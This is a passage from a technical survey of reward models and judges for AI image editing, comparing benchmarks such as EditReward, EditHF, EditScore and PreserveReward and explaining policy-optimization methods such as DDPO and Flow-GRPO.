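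The other ablations show smaller differences, and one of them is a reason for caution about the rest. Adding the two means scored 59.63 on GenAI-Bench and averaging them scored 63.97, but a sum is twice an average, so both rules rank any given set of outputs identically. The four-point gap must come from training, either because the scale affected the optimization or by luck. Giving each quality its own scoring head instead of using a shared one raised the score by about as much, from 60.17 to 63.97, so that gain may be no more reliable. Taking the lower of the two means scored 59.96. On the team's own test set, summing scored higher than averaging.

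The size of the vision-language model made little difference. A version of EditReward built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 62.79 on GenAI-Bench, about one point below the 7-billion-parameter version.

### EditReward against general-purpose models

The table compares EditReward with judges that Wu and colleagues ran or took from earlier work. The GenAI-Bench and AURORA-Bench figures are accuracies in percent, and the ImagenHub figures are rank correlations multiplied by 100. AURORA-Bench concentrates on actions and on edits that need reasoning. The last column shows results on the EditReward team's own benchmark, EditReward-Bench, which requires the judge to order every pair in an item correctly. ADIEE is an earlier judge trained on about 100,000 machine-labeled examples.

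| Judge | GenAI-Bench | AURORA-Bench | ImagenHub | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditReward (MiMo-VL-7B) | 65.72 | 63.62 | 35.20 | 38.42 |
| EditReward (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 63.97 | 59.50 | 36.18 | 36.78 |
| ADIEE | 59.96 | 55.56 | 34.50 | – |
| GPT-5 | 59.61 | 47.27 | 40.85 | 37.81 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 57.01 | 47.63 | 41.62 | 38.02 |
| GPT-4o | 53.54 | 50.81 | 38.21 | 28.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no training on edits | 40.48 | 38.62 | 18.59 | 29.75 |

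Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the human ratings raised its scores on GenAI-Bench and AURORA-Bench by more than 20 points each and put it ahead of GPT-5, a large gain for a model of its size. Random guessing gets 25.9% on GenAI-Bench and 33.4% on AURORA-Bench, so scores in the sixties are well above chance.

EditReward does not lead on every benchmark. On ImagenHub it ranks fourth, behind Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, although Wu and colleagues describe its result as second-best. On their own test set, the better version leads Gemini-2.5-Flash by 0.4 points, a margin that a few items could reverse. The lead comes entirely from the three-edit items, where EditReward scored 42.7% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 39.9%. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash both did better than EditReward on the two-edit items and slightly better on the four-edit items.

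Wu and colleagues also tested EditReward on pictures from a source they had not used to train it. It picked the right edit in 47.8% of 253 pairs involving text in the image and 45.4% of 185 pairs involving style changes. GPT-4o's figures were 45.5% and 35.8%, so neither model looks dependable on these tasks.

### Vivid colors and altered backgrounds

In the appendix, Wu and colleagues describe two recurring differences between EditReward's scores and human ratings, one of which is a bias toward bright, saturated pictures. In their example, EditReward gave an over-saturated edit 3.8 out of 4, while experts gave it about 2. They suspect the bias comes from the vision-language model's earlier training.

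The second is over-editing. An editor made the requested change correctly but badly distorted the background, and EditReward still scored the result 3.5. The training labels should have penalized this, but they count over-editing as part of instruction following, so the model had no separate score for it to learn from. That may contribute to the problem, as may resolution. Wu and colleagues shrink training images to 448 × 448 pixels, at which a small change to a distant face can disappear. Neither factor explains why the model missed a severe distortion.

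Both faults matter more when the score is used as a reward than as a test, because an editor in training can raise its score by making colors more intense. Wu and colleagues used EditReward mainly to filter an editor's training data, where the faults do less damage because the editor isn't trained to maximize the score.

### One judge for several tasks

EditReward applies the same two questions to every kind of edit, which can be a poor fit. For example, ByteDance's *OneReward* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an editor whose user marks the region to change. The editor can fill the region with something described in words, including lettering, extend a picture past its borders, or remove an object. A convincing new object in the marked region is a success if the task is filling but a failure if the task is removal, so a judge that sees only the pictures cannot know which score to give.

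Gong and colleagues use a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge. It receives two edits, the name of the task and the name of one quality, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the first edit is better on that quality. For the training data, annotators looked at four edits of the same request and picked the best and the worst separately for structure, consistency with the surroundings, match to the text, and aesthetics. For removal, they judged only how cleanly the object had been removed. They dropped a quality when the four edits hardly differed on it. The same edit could therefore win on one quality and lose on another, and annotators did not have to decide which quality mattered more. Gong and colleagues describe the data as large-scale but do not give a count.

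Gong and colleagues chose comparisons over single scores partly because most of the picture stays the same when only a marked region is edited, and they argue that this unchanged background dominates a single score. On held-out pairs, the judge agreed with people 85% of the time on removal and 80 to 84% on how well the image matched the text, but only 71 to 75% on consistency, structure and visual appeal. The researchers suggest that matching pictures to words comes more easily because the underlying model had already learned it.

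During editor training, a copy of the original editor makes one edit and the editor in training makes a second. The reward is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the second edit is better. In a study with 40 participants, the resulting editor, Seedream 3.0 Fill, produced usable results for 69% of filling requests, against 52% for the best commercial rival, and for 82% of removals, against 74% for Adobe Photoshop. The rivals use different base models, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward. Gong and colleagues also compared the editor with its own base model, and people preferred the reward-trained version more often on every task. Seedream 3.0 Fill's weak point was matching the style of the surrounding picture, where it scored 3.76 out of 5 against Ideogram's 4.13.

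### How many human ratings a judge needs

For *HP-Edit*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei collected only 50 to 100 human-rated edits for each of eight tasks, or 400 to 800 in all. Annotators gave each edit one score from 0 to 5. The researchers then rewrote an existing vision-language model's scoring instructions for each task until its scores matched the human ones, without training the model. They mostly added questions, such as whether the original object had been completely replaced. They call the result HP-Scorer.

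HP-Scorer then replaced the annotators used in other work. It scored a pool of edits that Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 had made from real photographs, and the team discarded every request on which the editor already earned 5 out of 5, leaving 55,795 requests. Reward training on all the requests with a basic scoring prompt lowered the editor's score from 4.472 to 4.391. Training on only the harder requests raised it to 4.577, and using task-specific prompts raised it to 4.667.

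The scorer that produced these numbers uses the same prompts as the scorer that supplies the reward, so its scores were likely to rise. Human ratings are better evidence, and they rose by a similar amount, from 4.337 to 4.554. The gains were largest for changing colors, blurring backgrounds and relighting, while object swapping did not improve.

The results on GEdit-Bench are less clear. Li, Wang and colleagues report a rise from 7.54 to 8.30 on the English instructions and from 8.12 to 8.30 on the Chinese ones. HP-Edit's three figures are identical in both languages, to two decimals. If one set is a copy of the other, the true English gain could be much smaller than 0.76. Li, Wang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.89 between HP-Scorer and human judgments on GEdit-Bench edits. That is high, but a reward has to rank several decent edits of one request, and a high correlation is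 harder to reach there than on a set that includes outright failures.

The largest data set of human preferences is *EditHF-1M* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026). It contains just over a million edited images, made by running 23 editors on 44,300 source images covering 43 tasks. For each source image, three annotators ranked all the edits on visual quality, instruction following and preservation. When agreement was low, the edits went to three more annotators. Each ranking of 23 edits yields 253 pairs, giving 29.1 million pairs in total. Five annotators also scored 49,400 of the edits individually, for 148,000 scores.

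The judge, EditHF, outputs one score per quality, so a developer can read preservation separately. Xu and colleagues trained it first to sort edits into five verbal grades from "bad" to "excellent", then to predict exact scores, and finally to order pairs, starting with those furthest apart in the ranking. Their ablation is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding on losses. On held-out pairs, accuracy on each quality was 78% after training on scores alone, 87 to 88% after training on pairs alone, and 92 to 93% after training on both.

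Accuracy is that high partly because many of the test pairs are easy, since the 23 editors range from InstructPix2Pix to Google's Nano Banana. On the EditScore team's EditReward-Bench, EditHF scored 77.5%, compared with 75.2% for GPT-5 and 71.3% for EditReward. On GenAI-Bench, it beat EditReward by only about two points, 67.9% to 65.7%.

Xu and colleagues report that EditReward picked the better edit in only 34 to 37% of their own test pairs, and they attribute this to its narrow training data. These accuracies are hard to reconcile with the same comparison's rank correlations between EditReward and people, which are 0.37 to 0.43 within groups. Correlations that high should put accuracy above 50%. The scores may have entered the calculation with the wrong sign. If so, the correct accuracies would be about 63 to 66%, close to EditReward's results elsewhere.

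Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an editor on a fixed set of paired edits, lowering its error on the chosen edit in each pair and raising it on the rejected one. Training Qwen-Image-Edit this way on 18,000 pairs that EditHF had picked from the editor's own outputs raised its human scores on the EditHF-1M test from 75.4 to 78.4 out of 100. Training it instead on 22,000 pairs drawn from many editors raised them to 84.3. The second result is less a test of the reward model than it seems, because some of the chosen edits came from stronger closed editors, which Qwen-Image-Edit was partly learning to imitate. On the other test sets, the larger of the two gains ranged from about 1% to 7%.

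### Human labels, machine labels and aging

Most of the work of using human labels comes at the start. Having three annotators rank each of 44,300 groups takes about 133,000 sessions, each covering about 23 pictures on three qualities. The trained reward model then takes little compute to run. EditReward scores an edit in about a quarter of a second, so the 576 calls in one of Luo and colleagues' training steps would take under two and a half minutes on one GPU. Machine labels save annotators' time but repeat the labeling model's errors.

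Human and machine labels also tend to contain different kinds of error. When a human annotator misses a small change in the background, other annotators mostly don't make the same error, so such errors tend to cancel over tens of thousands of examples. If a vision-language model regularly misses such changes, the error recurs throughout its labels, and a judge trained on them learns to make it too. The available comparisons favor human labels. EditReward beat the machine-labeled ADIEE by about six points on GenAI-Bench and eight on AURORA-Bench, but by less than one on ImagenHub. Xu and colleagues reported that EditScore, which learned from GPT-4.1's scores, reached 50.2% on GenAI-Bench and 42.2% on AURORA-Bench, well below EditReward. But none of these comparisons used the same model trained on the same edits with only the source of the labels changed, so some of the gap may come from other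 differences.

Human labels also go out of date. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* found that the best general-purpose models outperformed the open reward models, including those trained on human preferences. Many of its test pairs compare two edits by the same editor, which EditReward's training data hardly covers. If each of the six editors supplied two of the 12 candidates, only one pair in eleven compares edits from the same editor. EditHF-1M has no such pairs, since each editor contributed one edit per request. A reward model trained mostly on pairs from different editors can do well by recognizing the look of a weak editor, but this doesn't help when every edit in a group comes from the same strong editor.

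Reward models also age because general models keep improving while a fine-tuned judge stays on the model it started from. GPT-5 was the strongest competing model when EditReward came out, and newer general models are well ahead of it on preservation. A developer can retrain on a newer base model with the old ratings, but the ratings would still describe edits from mid-2025. Most teams can't collect new ones at EditHF's scale for every generation of editors. HP-Edit's few hundred ratings are easy to renew, and its scorer can move to a newer vision-language model if some of the prompts are rewritten. ByteDance's Edit-R1, from the same month, keeps human pairs but uses them to train a verifier.

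A fixed scoring scale can also become less useful as editors improve. Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 averaged 4.47 out of 5 on HP-Scorer before any reward training, which left little room to distinguish good edits from better ones. OneReward avoids a fixed ceiling by judging only whether a new edit is better than a reference edit. Gong and colleagues also tried generating the reference with a running average of the editor in training, so that the comparison gets harder as the editor improves. They warn that a weak reference makes the comparison too easy and encourages reward hacking.

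## Vision-language models as scorers and verifiers

Most teams take their reward from an existing vision-language model instead of collecting human ratings. The same kind of model can agree with people on about 60% or about 75% of pairs, depending on how researchers turn its answer into a score.

### Copying a larger model's scores

GPT-4.1 is too slow and expensive to call throughout reward training, so Luo and colleagues had it score a fixed set of edits once, then trained smaller models, called EditScore, to reproduce the scores.

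To build the set, Luo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B write instructions for varied images and kept 1,000 dissimilar instructions for each type of edit. Five editors, drawn at random from a pool, carried out each instruction. GPT-4.1 separately scored each result for semantic consistency, which covers instruction following and preservation, and for perceptual quality, with written reasons. Luo and colleagues then discarded instructions for which even the best edit scored badly, as well as those for which all the edits scored about the same. The second filter removes uninformative examples, but it also removes close calls, which are common when a judge compares several edits by one strong editor.

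Versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters learned from 70,000 training items to write brief reasoning and then give a score from 0 to 25. The reward is the geometric mean of the two scores, as in GEdit-Bench's overall score.

On the EditScore team's EditReward-Bench, this training raised the 7B model's overall accuracy from 43.2% to 65.9%, above the untrained 72B model but below GPT-4.1's 70.5%. The 7B model's accuracy also depended on the range of marks, reaching 60.5% with marks from 0 to 10 and 62.9% with marks from 0 to 30.

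A judge that samples its reasoning at random gives somewhat different marks each time. Luo and colleagues take advantage of this by running EditScore four times on the same edit and averaging the scores:

| Judge | Overall, one pass | Overall, four passes | Preservation, one pass | Preservation, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-7B | 65.9% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 72.0% |
| EditScore-32B | 68.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% | 70.4% |
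| EditScore-72B | 70.3% | 76.3% | 58.6% | 73.5% |

With its scores averaged over four passes, the 7B version beats GPT-4.1, its teacher, though the teacher's scores were not averaged. It also beats a single pass of the 32B version and takes less time, because it reads the images only once for all four passes.

Averaging cancels some of the random error in each pass and also breaks ties, and the two effects are hard to separate. Ties count as errors, so if a single pass ties on 20% of pairs, breaking those ties at random would by itself add 10 points. Tie-breaking probably explains why preservation gains twice as much as the overall score. The preservation mark is a single whole number, while the overall score combines two marks and ties less often. The gain is not only an artifact of counting ties as errors, though. When Luo and colleagues trained an editor on the averaged scores, it improved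 faster and ended higher than with single scores.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a better teacher makes a better student. They trained two 7B judges on the same edits, one with GPT-4.1's scores and one with GPT-5's. GPT-5 agrees with people more often, yet the two students performed almost equally, at 63.8% and 63.7%. GPT-4.1's student spread its scores more widely, with a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53, and the editor trained on it scored 0.08 points higher out of 10 on GEdit-Bench. Luo and colleagues conclude that the spread of a reward can matter more than the accuracy of its source, but their evidence is one small difference between two training runs. The safer reading is that, at this model size and with this much data, something other than GPT-4.1's mistakes was limiting the student.

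### Reading the score from token probabilities

The UniWorld team's Edit-R1 scores edits with a vision-language model, without training it further. The prompt contains the original and edited images, the instruction and requirements for that type of edit, and asks for a rating from 0 to 5. A 0 means the editor changed the wrong object or failed the requirements, and a 5 means it met them and the result looks good.

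A language model doesn't produce a rating directly. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and normally a program picks one token from that distribution. The UniWorld team skips the picking. It takes the probabilities of the six tokens "0" to "5", rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the expected value:

s = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

Dividing by 5 gives a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose the model judges two attempts at "make the car red":

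| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely token | Expected value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| Edit B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.80 | 0.76 |

If the program took only the most likely token, both edits would get a 4 and the pair would provide no training signal. But the model gives 5 a higher probability than 3 for edit A, and the reverse for edit B.

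The team tested the method against human comparisons of edits made from 200 source images and instructions. The expected value agreed with people on 74.74% of pairs, compared with 60.82% for a score that the model wrote out. The probability of "yes" when the model was asked "did the edit succeed?" agreed on 67.01%, and UnifiedReward, an existing reward model for several visual tasks, agreed on 65.46%.

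The test probably contained only 194 pairs, or about one per request, because every percentage the team reports for it matches a whole number out of 194 (74.74% is 145 out of 194, for instance). At that size, chance alone can move a result by three points or more in either direction. Chance doesn't easily explain the expected value's lead, but the order of the methods below it is uncertain.

The judge generates only one token per edit, needs no labels, and can be replaced whenever a better model comes out. The main drawback is that it gives the whole edit a single score, so a developer can't see or reweight preservation separately. The method may also be fragile. The UniWorld team used it to improve Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, but when Zhao and colleagues trained the same editor this way on different data, its GEdit-Bench score fell from 7.54 to 4.06.

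### Describing the differences before scoring

Zhao and colleagues based their labeling procedure for FIRM on their finding that models often describe changes that they overlook when rating. They prompt a strong vision-language model for the obvious differences between the source image and the edit, instructing it to describe the changed thing in each picture separately before comparing them. They also prompt it for every difference in detail, including the number, shape, texture and position of objects. The model merges the answers into one report. A judge then uses the report, both pictures and the instruction to score the edit from 1 to 5 for execution and for consistency, FIRM's names for instruction following and preservation.

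The consistency scale is based on counting unrequested changes. An edit gets 5 if it contains only the requested changes, 4 if it has one significant unrequested change or one or two minor ones, and lower scores as unrequested changes increase. Most of the scoring is therefore listing the differences between the original and edited images, and the rest is deciding which of them the instruction required. Under the prompt, the scorer does not penalize background revealed by a removal, or physical consequences such as wet ground after the user asks for rain. It also ignores small shifts in sharpness, color temperature and saturation, so a reward built on these labels should do little to stop an editor from shifting colors slightly with each edit.

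The FIRM-Edit-370K data set has 190,174 scores for execution and 180,102 for consistency. Bad edits are rare in public editing data, so Zhao and colleagues rewrote some instructions so that they no longer matched their pictures. With these added, 49,819 edits have the lowest execution score, 1. Only 16,004 edits, about 8%, have a 4, which is a weakness because a judge of strong editors mostly has to tell 4s from 5s.

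Zhao and colleagues used these labels to train FIRM-Edit-8B, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B. The model takes the pictures and the instruction and gives a brief reason and a score. It doesn't write a difference report, so it must have learned from the labels what the report would have provided. On FIRM-Bench, training reduced the average error from 0.66 to 0.53 for execution and from 1.12 to 0.73 for consistency.

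FIRM-Edit-8B's consistency error is less impressive than it looks, because the human scores in FIRM-Bench are far less evenly spread than Zhao and colleagues describe. Of the 256 edits with a consistency score, 238 have a 3, 4 or 5, so a judge that always answered 4 would be off by only 0.76 on average. FIRM-Edit-8B barely beats that, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B does worse, at 0.91. On execution, always answering 4 gives an error of 0.95, so FIRM-Edit-8B's 0.53 reflects real skill.

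Vision-language models also do worse on preservation in ranking tests. Li and colleagues found that the FIRM judge picked the better-preserved edit in 53.7% of pairs on the EditScore team's EditReward-Bench. The five-point scale must explain part of this low accuracy, since it leaves many pairs tied.

### Turning the request into a checklist

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*, replace the single question about quality with a list of smaller questions. Their ByteDance framework, Edit-R1, is unrelated to the UniWorld team's framework of the same name.

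Before any editing, a ByteDance vision-language model, Seed-1.5-VL, receives the source image and the instruction and writes ten yes-or-no questions. Three or four are about whether the editor made the requested change, three or four about whether particular things stayed the same, and two or three about whether the picture looks right. Since the questions depend only on the source image and the instruction, the same ten apply to every edit in a group.

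To get examples of good checking, Guo and colleagues then took 200,000 requests, half chosen at random and half chosen by GPT-4o for difficulty, and produced about two million edits with FLUX.1 Kontext, BAGEL and SeedEdit 3.0. Several vision-language models reasoned through the questions for each edit and gave it a score from 0 to 10. Seed-1.5-VL generated reference answers, and Guo and colleagues kept the reasoning that best matched them. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the selected reasoning.

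One worked example in the paper shows what the checklist can and can't fix. The request was to turn a modern garage into a Chinese-style one, with a white and a black sports car parked inside. The verifier answered yes to eight questions, on details such as the wooden doors, tiled roof and color tone. It answered no to the two about whether each car still looked the same, because the editor had changed the bodywork of both. The average was 0.8. The verifier then reasoned that the instruction was about style and did not ask for the cars to stay the same, and gave a score of 7, meaning close to usable.

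That reasoning is wrong by the usual definition of preservation, because nobody asked for different cars. The checklist made sure the verifier noticed the problem. Guo and colleagues deliberately keep the final score separate from the checklist so that a long list of trivial passes can't hide one fatal failure, but this also left the verifier free to dismiss the problem.

To bring the verifier's scores closer to people's preferences, Guo and colleagues collected about 10,000 pairs of edits in which an annotator had picked the better one. The verifier scores one edit at a time, so these comparisons don't provide a correct score to train it toward. To address this, they developed a training method called Group Contrastive Preference Optimization (GCPO).

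GCPO has the verifier judge each edit in a pair N times. Each judgment has its own reasoning and its own score, τ. A judgment of the preferred edit earns the fraction of the other edit's scores that it beats, and a judgment of the rejected edit earns the fraction of the preferred edit's scores that it falls below:

r_j(preferred) = (number of rejected-edit scores below τ_j) / N

r_j(rejected) = (number of preferred-edit scores above τ_j) / N

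Ties earn nothing. Suppose N is 3:

| Edit | Score | Reward | Reward minus the edit's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 8 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Preferred | 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Preferred | 5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Rejected | 7 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Rejected | 5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1.00 | +0.33 |

Training makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning that led it to score the preferred edit 8 and the rejected edit 4, and less likely to produce the reasoning that led it to score them 5 and 7. The method specifies only which edit should score higher, not how high the scores should be.

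GCPO can make an uncertain verifier more reliable, but because of the subtraction it can't correct a mistake that the verifier makes consistently, a limitation that Guo and colleagues don't discuss. If all three judgments of the preferred edit beat all three of the other, every reward is 1, every difference is 0 and the verifier learns nothing, which is fine. But it also learns nothing if it gets the pair completely wrong every time, since every reward is then 0 and so is every difference.

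On the team's own test pairs, the 7B verifier scored 68.9% with reasoning alone, 70.9% with a checklist alone, and 75.4% with both. GCPO raised that to 82.2%. The 3B version gained much less from GCPO, going from 69.3% to 72.0%. The checklist also helped Seed-1.5-VL, which had no training on edits. It scored 72.2% with reasoning alone and 79.3% when it reasoned through the checklist questions.

The editors that produced these test pairs include those that supplied the training data, so the public test, the EditScore team's EditReward-Bench, is fairer. On that benchmark, GCPO raised the 7B verifier from 73.3% to 78.2%, compared with 72.7% for EditScore-7B with four passes. Guo and colleagues told their annotators to judge mainly by instruction following and overall quality, so the human pairs may have improved the verifier's judgment of preservation less than its judgment of other criteria.

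### A judge for preservation alone

PreserveReward, the November 2026 model from Li and colleagues, gives a single score from 0 to 25 for how well an edit preserves the parts of the image that the instruction didn't ask to change. It isn't meant to judge whether the requested edit was made, so it can't serve as a complete reward on its own.

The model writes some reasoning and then a score, and training acts on the probabilities of all 26 possible scores. If y is the reference score and p(s) the model's probability for score s, the loss is

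L = Σ p(s) · ((s − y) / 25)²

This is stricter than checking only the expected score. If y is 20 and the model puts half its probability on 15 and half on 25, its expected score is exactly right, but the loss is 0.04 because both scores are off by five points.

A loss on the score doesn't teach the model where to look, so Li and colleagues use a method they call on-policy self-distillation. During training, they crop the same small region from the source image and the edit and place the two crops side by side. Two teachers, both running averages of the model, see these crops. The local teacher receives only the instruction and the crops. The joint teacher also receives the full images, so it can check whether a change in one spot makes sense in the whole scene.

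The student writes its reasoning from the full pictures, and each teacher then gives its own probabilities for every next word in that text. Suppose the edit has garbled the logo on a man's jacket and the student has written "the jacket is". From the full picture, "unchanged" looks likely, but a teacher with a close-up of the logo would give more weight to "altered". Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, and over many examples the student should learn to detect from the full picture what the teachers detect in the crops. After training, the student no longer needs the teachers or their crops.

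A teacher can still score a close-up inaccurately, so Li and colleagues correct the teachers' scores before the student learns from them. They replace each teacher's score distribution with the closest one whose expected squared error, measured as in the loss above, is at most 0.01, which corresponds to being off by about 2.5 points out of 25. They multiply each probability by e^(−λd), where d is the squared error of that score and λ is just large enough to meet the limit. For example, if the reference is 20 and a teacher splits its probability evenly between 20 and 10, the expected error is 0.08. The correction leaves about 94% on the 20 and 6% on the 10.

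In the final step, Li and colleagues choose between the teachers for each batch. They compute the direction in which each teacher would push the model's weights and compare it with the direction that reduces the scoring loss. They use the teacher whose direction is closer, or neither if both point the opposite way.

In ablations on the EditScore team's EditReward-Bench, untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored 39.8% on preservation. Training with the scoring loss alone, the simplest component, raised this to 67.3%. That is about two-thirds of the total gain, and some of it must come from breaking the many ties an untrained model produces. Adding only the local teacher to the scoring loss gave 72.4%, and adding only the joint teacher gave 73.5%. The full method reached 80.6%. Removing the score correction lowered this to 74.2%, and removing the choice between teachers lowered it to 75.9%.

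The table gives preservation accuracy on that test set and two others. EBench-18K is a set of edits with human preservation ratings, which Li and colleagues turned into pairs.

| Judge | EditReward-Bench (EditScore team) | EditReward-Compass | EBench-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 82.7% | 79.7% | 77.9% |
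| GPT-6-Sol | 79.0% | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| EditScore-7B | 59.1% | 53.2% | 64.4% |
| FIRM-8B | 53.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% |

A 9B model that a lab can run on its own machines is now about as good at scoring edits as OpenAI's current models, and the 27B version is better on all three sets. This is a considerable advance for reward training.

PreserveReward-9B's lead over other reward models is smaller than it appears in the table. The EditScore figures on the first test set match Luo and colleagues' single-pass results. With four passes, EditScore-7B reached 72.0% on that set, so the gap is closer to 9 points than 21. Li and colleagues also leave out some of the strongest competing models, including EditHF and SpatialReward.

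The training set has only 12,231 edits, and 10,000 of them come from EditScore's data, which GPT-4.1 scored. If Li and colleagues kept those scores as their reference, PreserveReward learned mostly from a model that it now beats by about 20 points on preservation. That would suggest that GPT-4.1's scoring errors are fairly random and average out in training. The two models could also share errors of a kind that none of these tests cover.

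### Boxes around the edit

The student in PreserveReward learns to examine images closely without any help at scoring time. *SpatialReward* (Long, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the judge point to locations in the images. Long, Yang and colleagues argue that judges such as EditScore suffer from "attention collapse", paying almost no attention to the source image and rating the edited image alone. In one of their examples, EditScore missed that a doctor's mask had disappeared and that the patient had changed position.

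SpatialReward first writes the coordinates of a box around each edited object. It then uses the boxes to reason about the edit, and must check the whole scene before scoring. It judges image quality from the edited image alone. Long and colleagues trained it on 260,000 examples. For 100,000 of these, they reused edits from EditReward's data but replaced the human scores with new scores and reasoning from GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. GPT-5 saw the boxes drawn on the images, while Gemini handled edits to people and worked from crops. They then trained SpatialReward further with reinforcement learning on 7,000 hard cases, using Gemini-3.0-Flash to grade its answers.

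The 8B model improved on an EditScore of the same size by 11.3% on the EditScore team's EditReward-Bench and by 9.1% on MMRB2, another test set for judges. The boxes may not account for all of the gain, since SpatialReward also had more data and stronger teachers. They are also limited as a check on preservation, because a box around the edited object directs attention to where change is expected, and the damage that judges tend to miss is often elsewhere. The check of the whole scene has to catch that damage.

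SourceReward, also from 2026, works on attention more directly. According to Li and colleagues, it learns from preferences pooled across several judges and uses edit-centered cross-attention to assess instruction following and preservation.

### Whether reasoning before the score helps

Luo and colleagues found that reasoning first makes a judge more accurate. The UniWorld team found that it makes a judge much less accurate. Both may be right, because they got the score out of the model in different ways. The UniWorld team tried all four combinations:

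| | Model gives the score directly | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Score as written | 60.82% | 62.37% |
| Expected value from token probabilities | 74.74% | 63.40% |

Reasoning hurts only in the bottom row. When the model writes its score, reasoning adds about 1.5 percentage points. That is three pairs out of 194 and could be chance, but Luo and colleagues also saw gains with other models. Reasoning raised GPT-4.1 from 69.5% to 70.5%, GPT-5 from 74.1% to 75.5%, and their own trained 7B judge from 62.1% to 65.9%.

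*UniWorld-V2* attributes the drop to the model relying more on its own text than on the pictures once it has written a paragraph of justification. If that were the main problem, though, the written scores should have gotten worse too, and they didn't.

A simpler explanation is that reasoning removes most of the uncertainty from the score token's probabilities, which the expected value depends on. Without reasoning, a model that is uncertain between a 4 and a 5 splits the probability between them. After it has written that the car is red but the road has a slight color cast, almost all the probability falls on 4. Edits A and B from the earlier example would then both score about 4.0 and be tied again. The uncertainty now lies in which sentences the model happened to write. This would also explain why the two figures in the right-hand column are so close, since reading the probabilities adds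 little when one token has nearly all of them.

On this account, averaging several passes and reading the probabilities both estimate the score the model would give on average. Reading the probabilities takes a single step but works only if the model's earlier output hasn't already determined the score. Averaging also works after the model has reasoned, because the reasoning differs between passes, but it requires generating several times as much text.

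Reasoning most helped EditScore-7B, the only judge in these comparisons trained on edits. GPT-4.1's written reasons probably gave EditScore-7B information that a score alone could not, such as which object had changed. PreserveReward reasons before scoring and still trains on score probabilities, with good results, so reasoning and score probabilities can be combined when the training acts directly on the probabilities.

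None of this proves that a trained judge needs to reason. Nobody has trained PreserveReward without the reasoning, or read token probabilities from a version of EditScore that answers directly. EditReward, which writes nothing before it scores, reached 71.3% on the EditScore team's test set, almost as high as EditScore-7B with four passes of written reasoning.

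## Policy optimization for flow and diffusion editors

After a judge scores a group of edits, the developer must use the scores to update the editor's weights. Making high-scoring outputs more likely is easy with a language model, because it computes a probability for every word it writes. Flow and diffusion editors don't compute the probability of the images they produce, and training methods differ mainly in how they work around this.

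### Sampling as a chain of decisions

Countless chains of partly noisy images can lead to the same finished picture, and the picture's exact probability is a sum over all of them, which nobody can compute. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids the sum by treating sampling as a series of decisions. At each step, the model takes a partly noisy image and chooses a slightly cleaner one. Only the last step earns a reward, which comes from a scorer that rates the finished picture.

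This helps because common diffusion samplers draw the next image from a Gaussian distribution. The network supplies the mean and the sampler fixes the variance, so the probability of each step is an exact formula. The gradient of the expected reward is then

∇J = E [ Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · R(x_0, c) ]

where p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) is the probability of going from x_t to x_{t−1} and R is the final reward. Each term ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would make that step more probable. Steps that led to a high-reward picture get a large push and steps that led to a poor one get a small push. Black and colleagues call the method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

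The formula holds only for images generated with the current weights, so each update would need a new batch. To make several updates from one batch, Black and colleagues also multiply each term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one. They clip this ratio because the correction becomes inaccurate once the weights have changed a lot.

HIVE, the human-feedback editor from the same year, skipped sampling during training and instead multiplied the ordinary training loss by a function of the reward. Black and colleagues object that this improves the reward only approximately, because the training loss is just a bound on the log-probability. In their text-to-image tests, DDPO outperformed reward weighting even when the weighting was repeated over several rounds.

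*DPOK* (2023) took a similar approach the same month. According to Black and colleagues, it added a penalty for moving away from the original model and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, while DDPO trained on up to 398 prompts at once. Both papers drew on work by Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee, who had used the same kind of gradient to make a diffusion model's outputs match its training data more closely.

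### Adding randomness to a flow model

Flow editors don't fit this scheme because their usual sampler is deterministic. Given a partly noisy image, it assigns all the probability to one next image. If the weights change slightly, the solver produces a slightly different image and the old step's probability drops to zero, so training can't raise or lower that probability gradually. The finished image does have a probability density, but computing it requires measuring at every step how much the velocity field spreads neighboring images apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, reject this because it requires too much computation.

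They replace the deterministic sampler with a random one that gives the same distribution of images at every noise level. With step size Δ, the next image comes from a Gaussian with

mean = x_t − Δ · [ v + (σ_t² / 2t) · (x_t + (1 − t) v) ]

variance = σ_t² Δ

where v is the network's predicted velocity and σ_t = a √(t / (1 − t)) sets how much randomness to add. The expression x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise in the image: substituting x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t x_1 and v = x_1 − x_0 leaves x_1. So at each step the sampler removes a little more of the estimated noise than the deterministic solver would, and adds fresh noise to make up for it.

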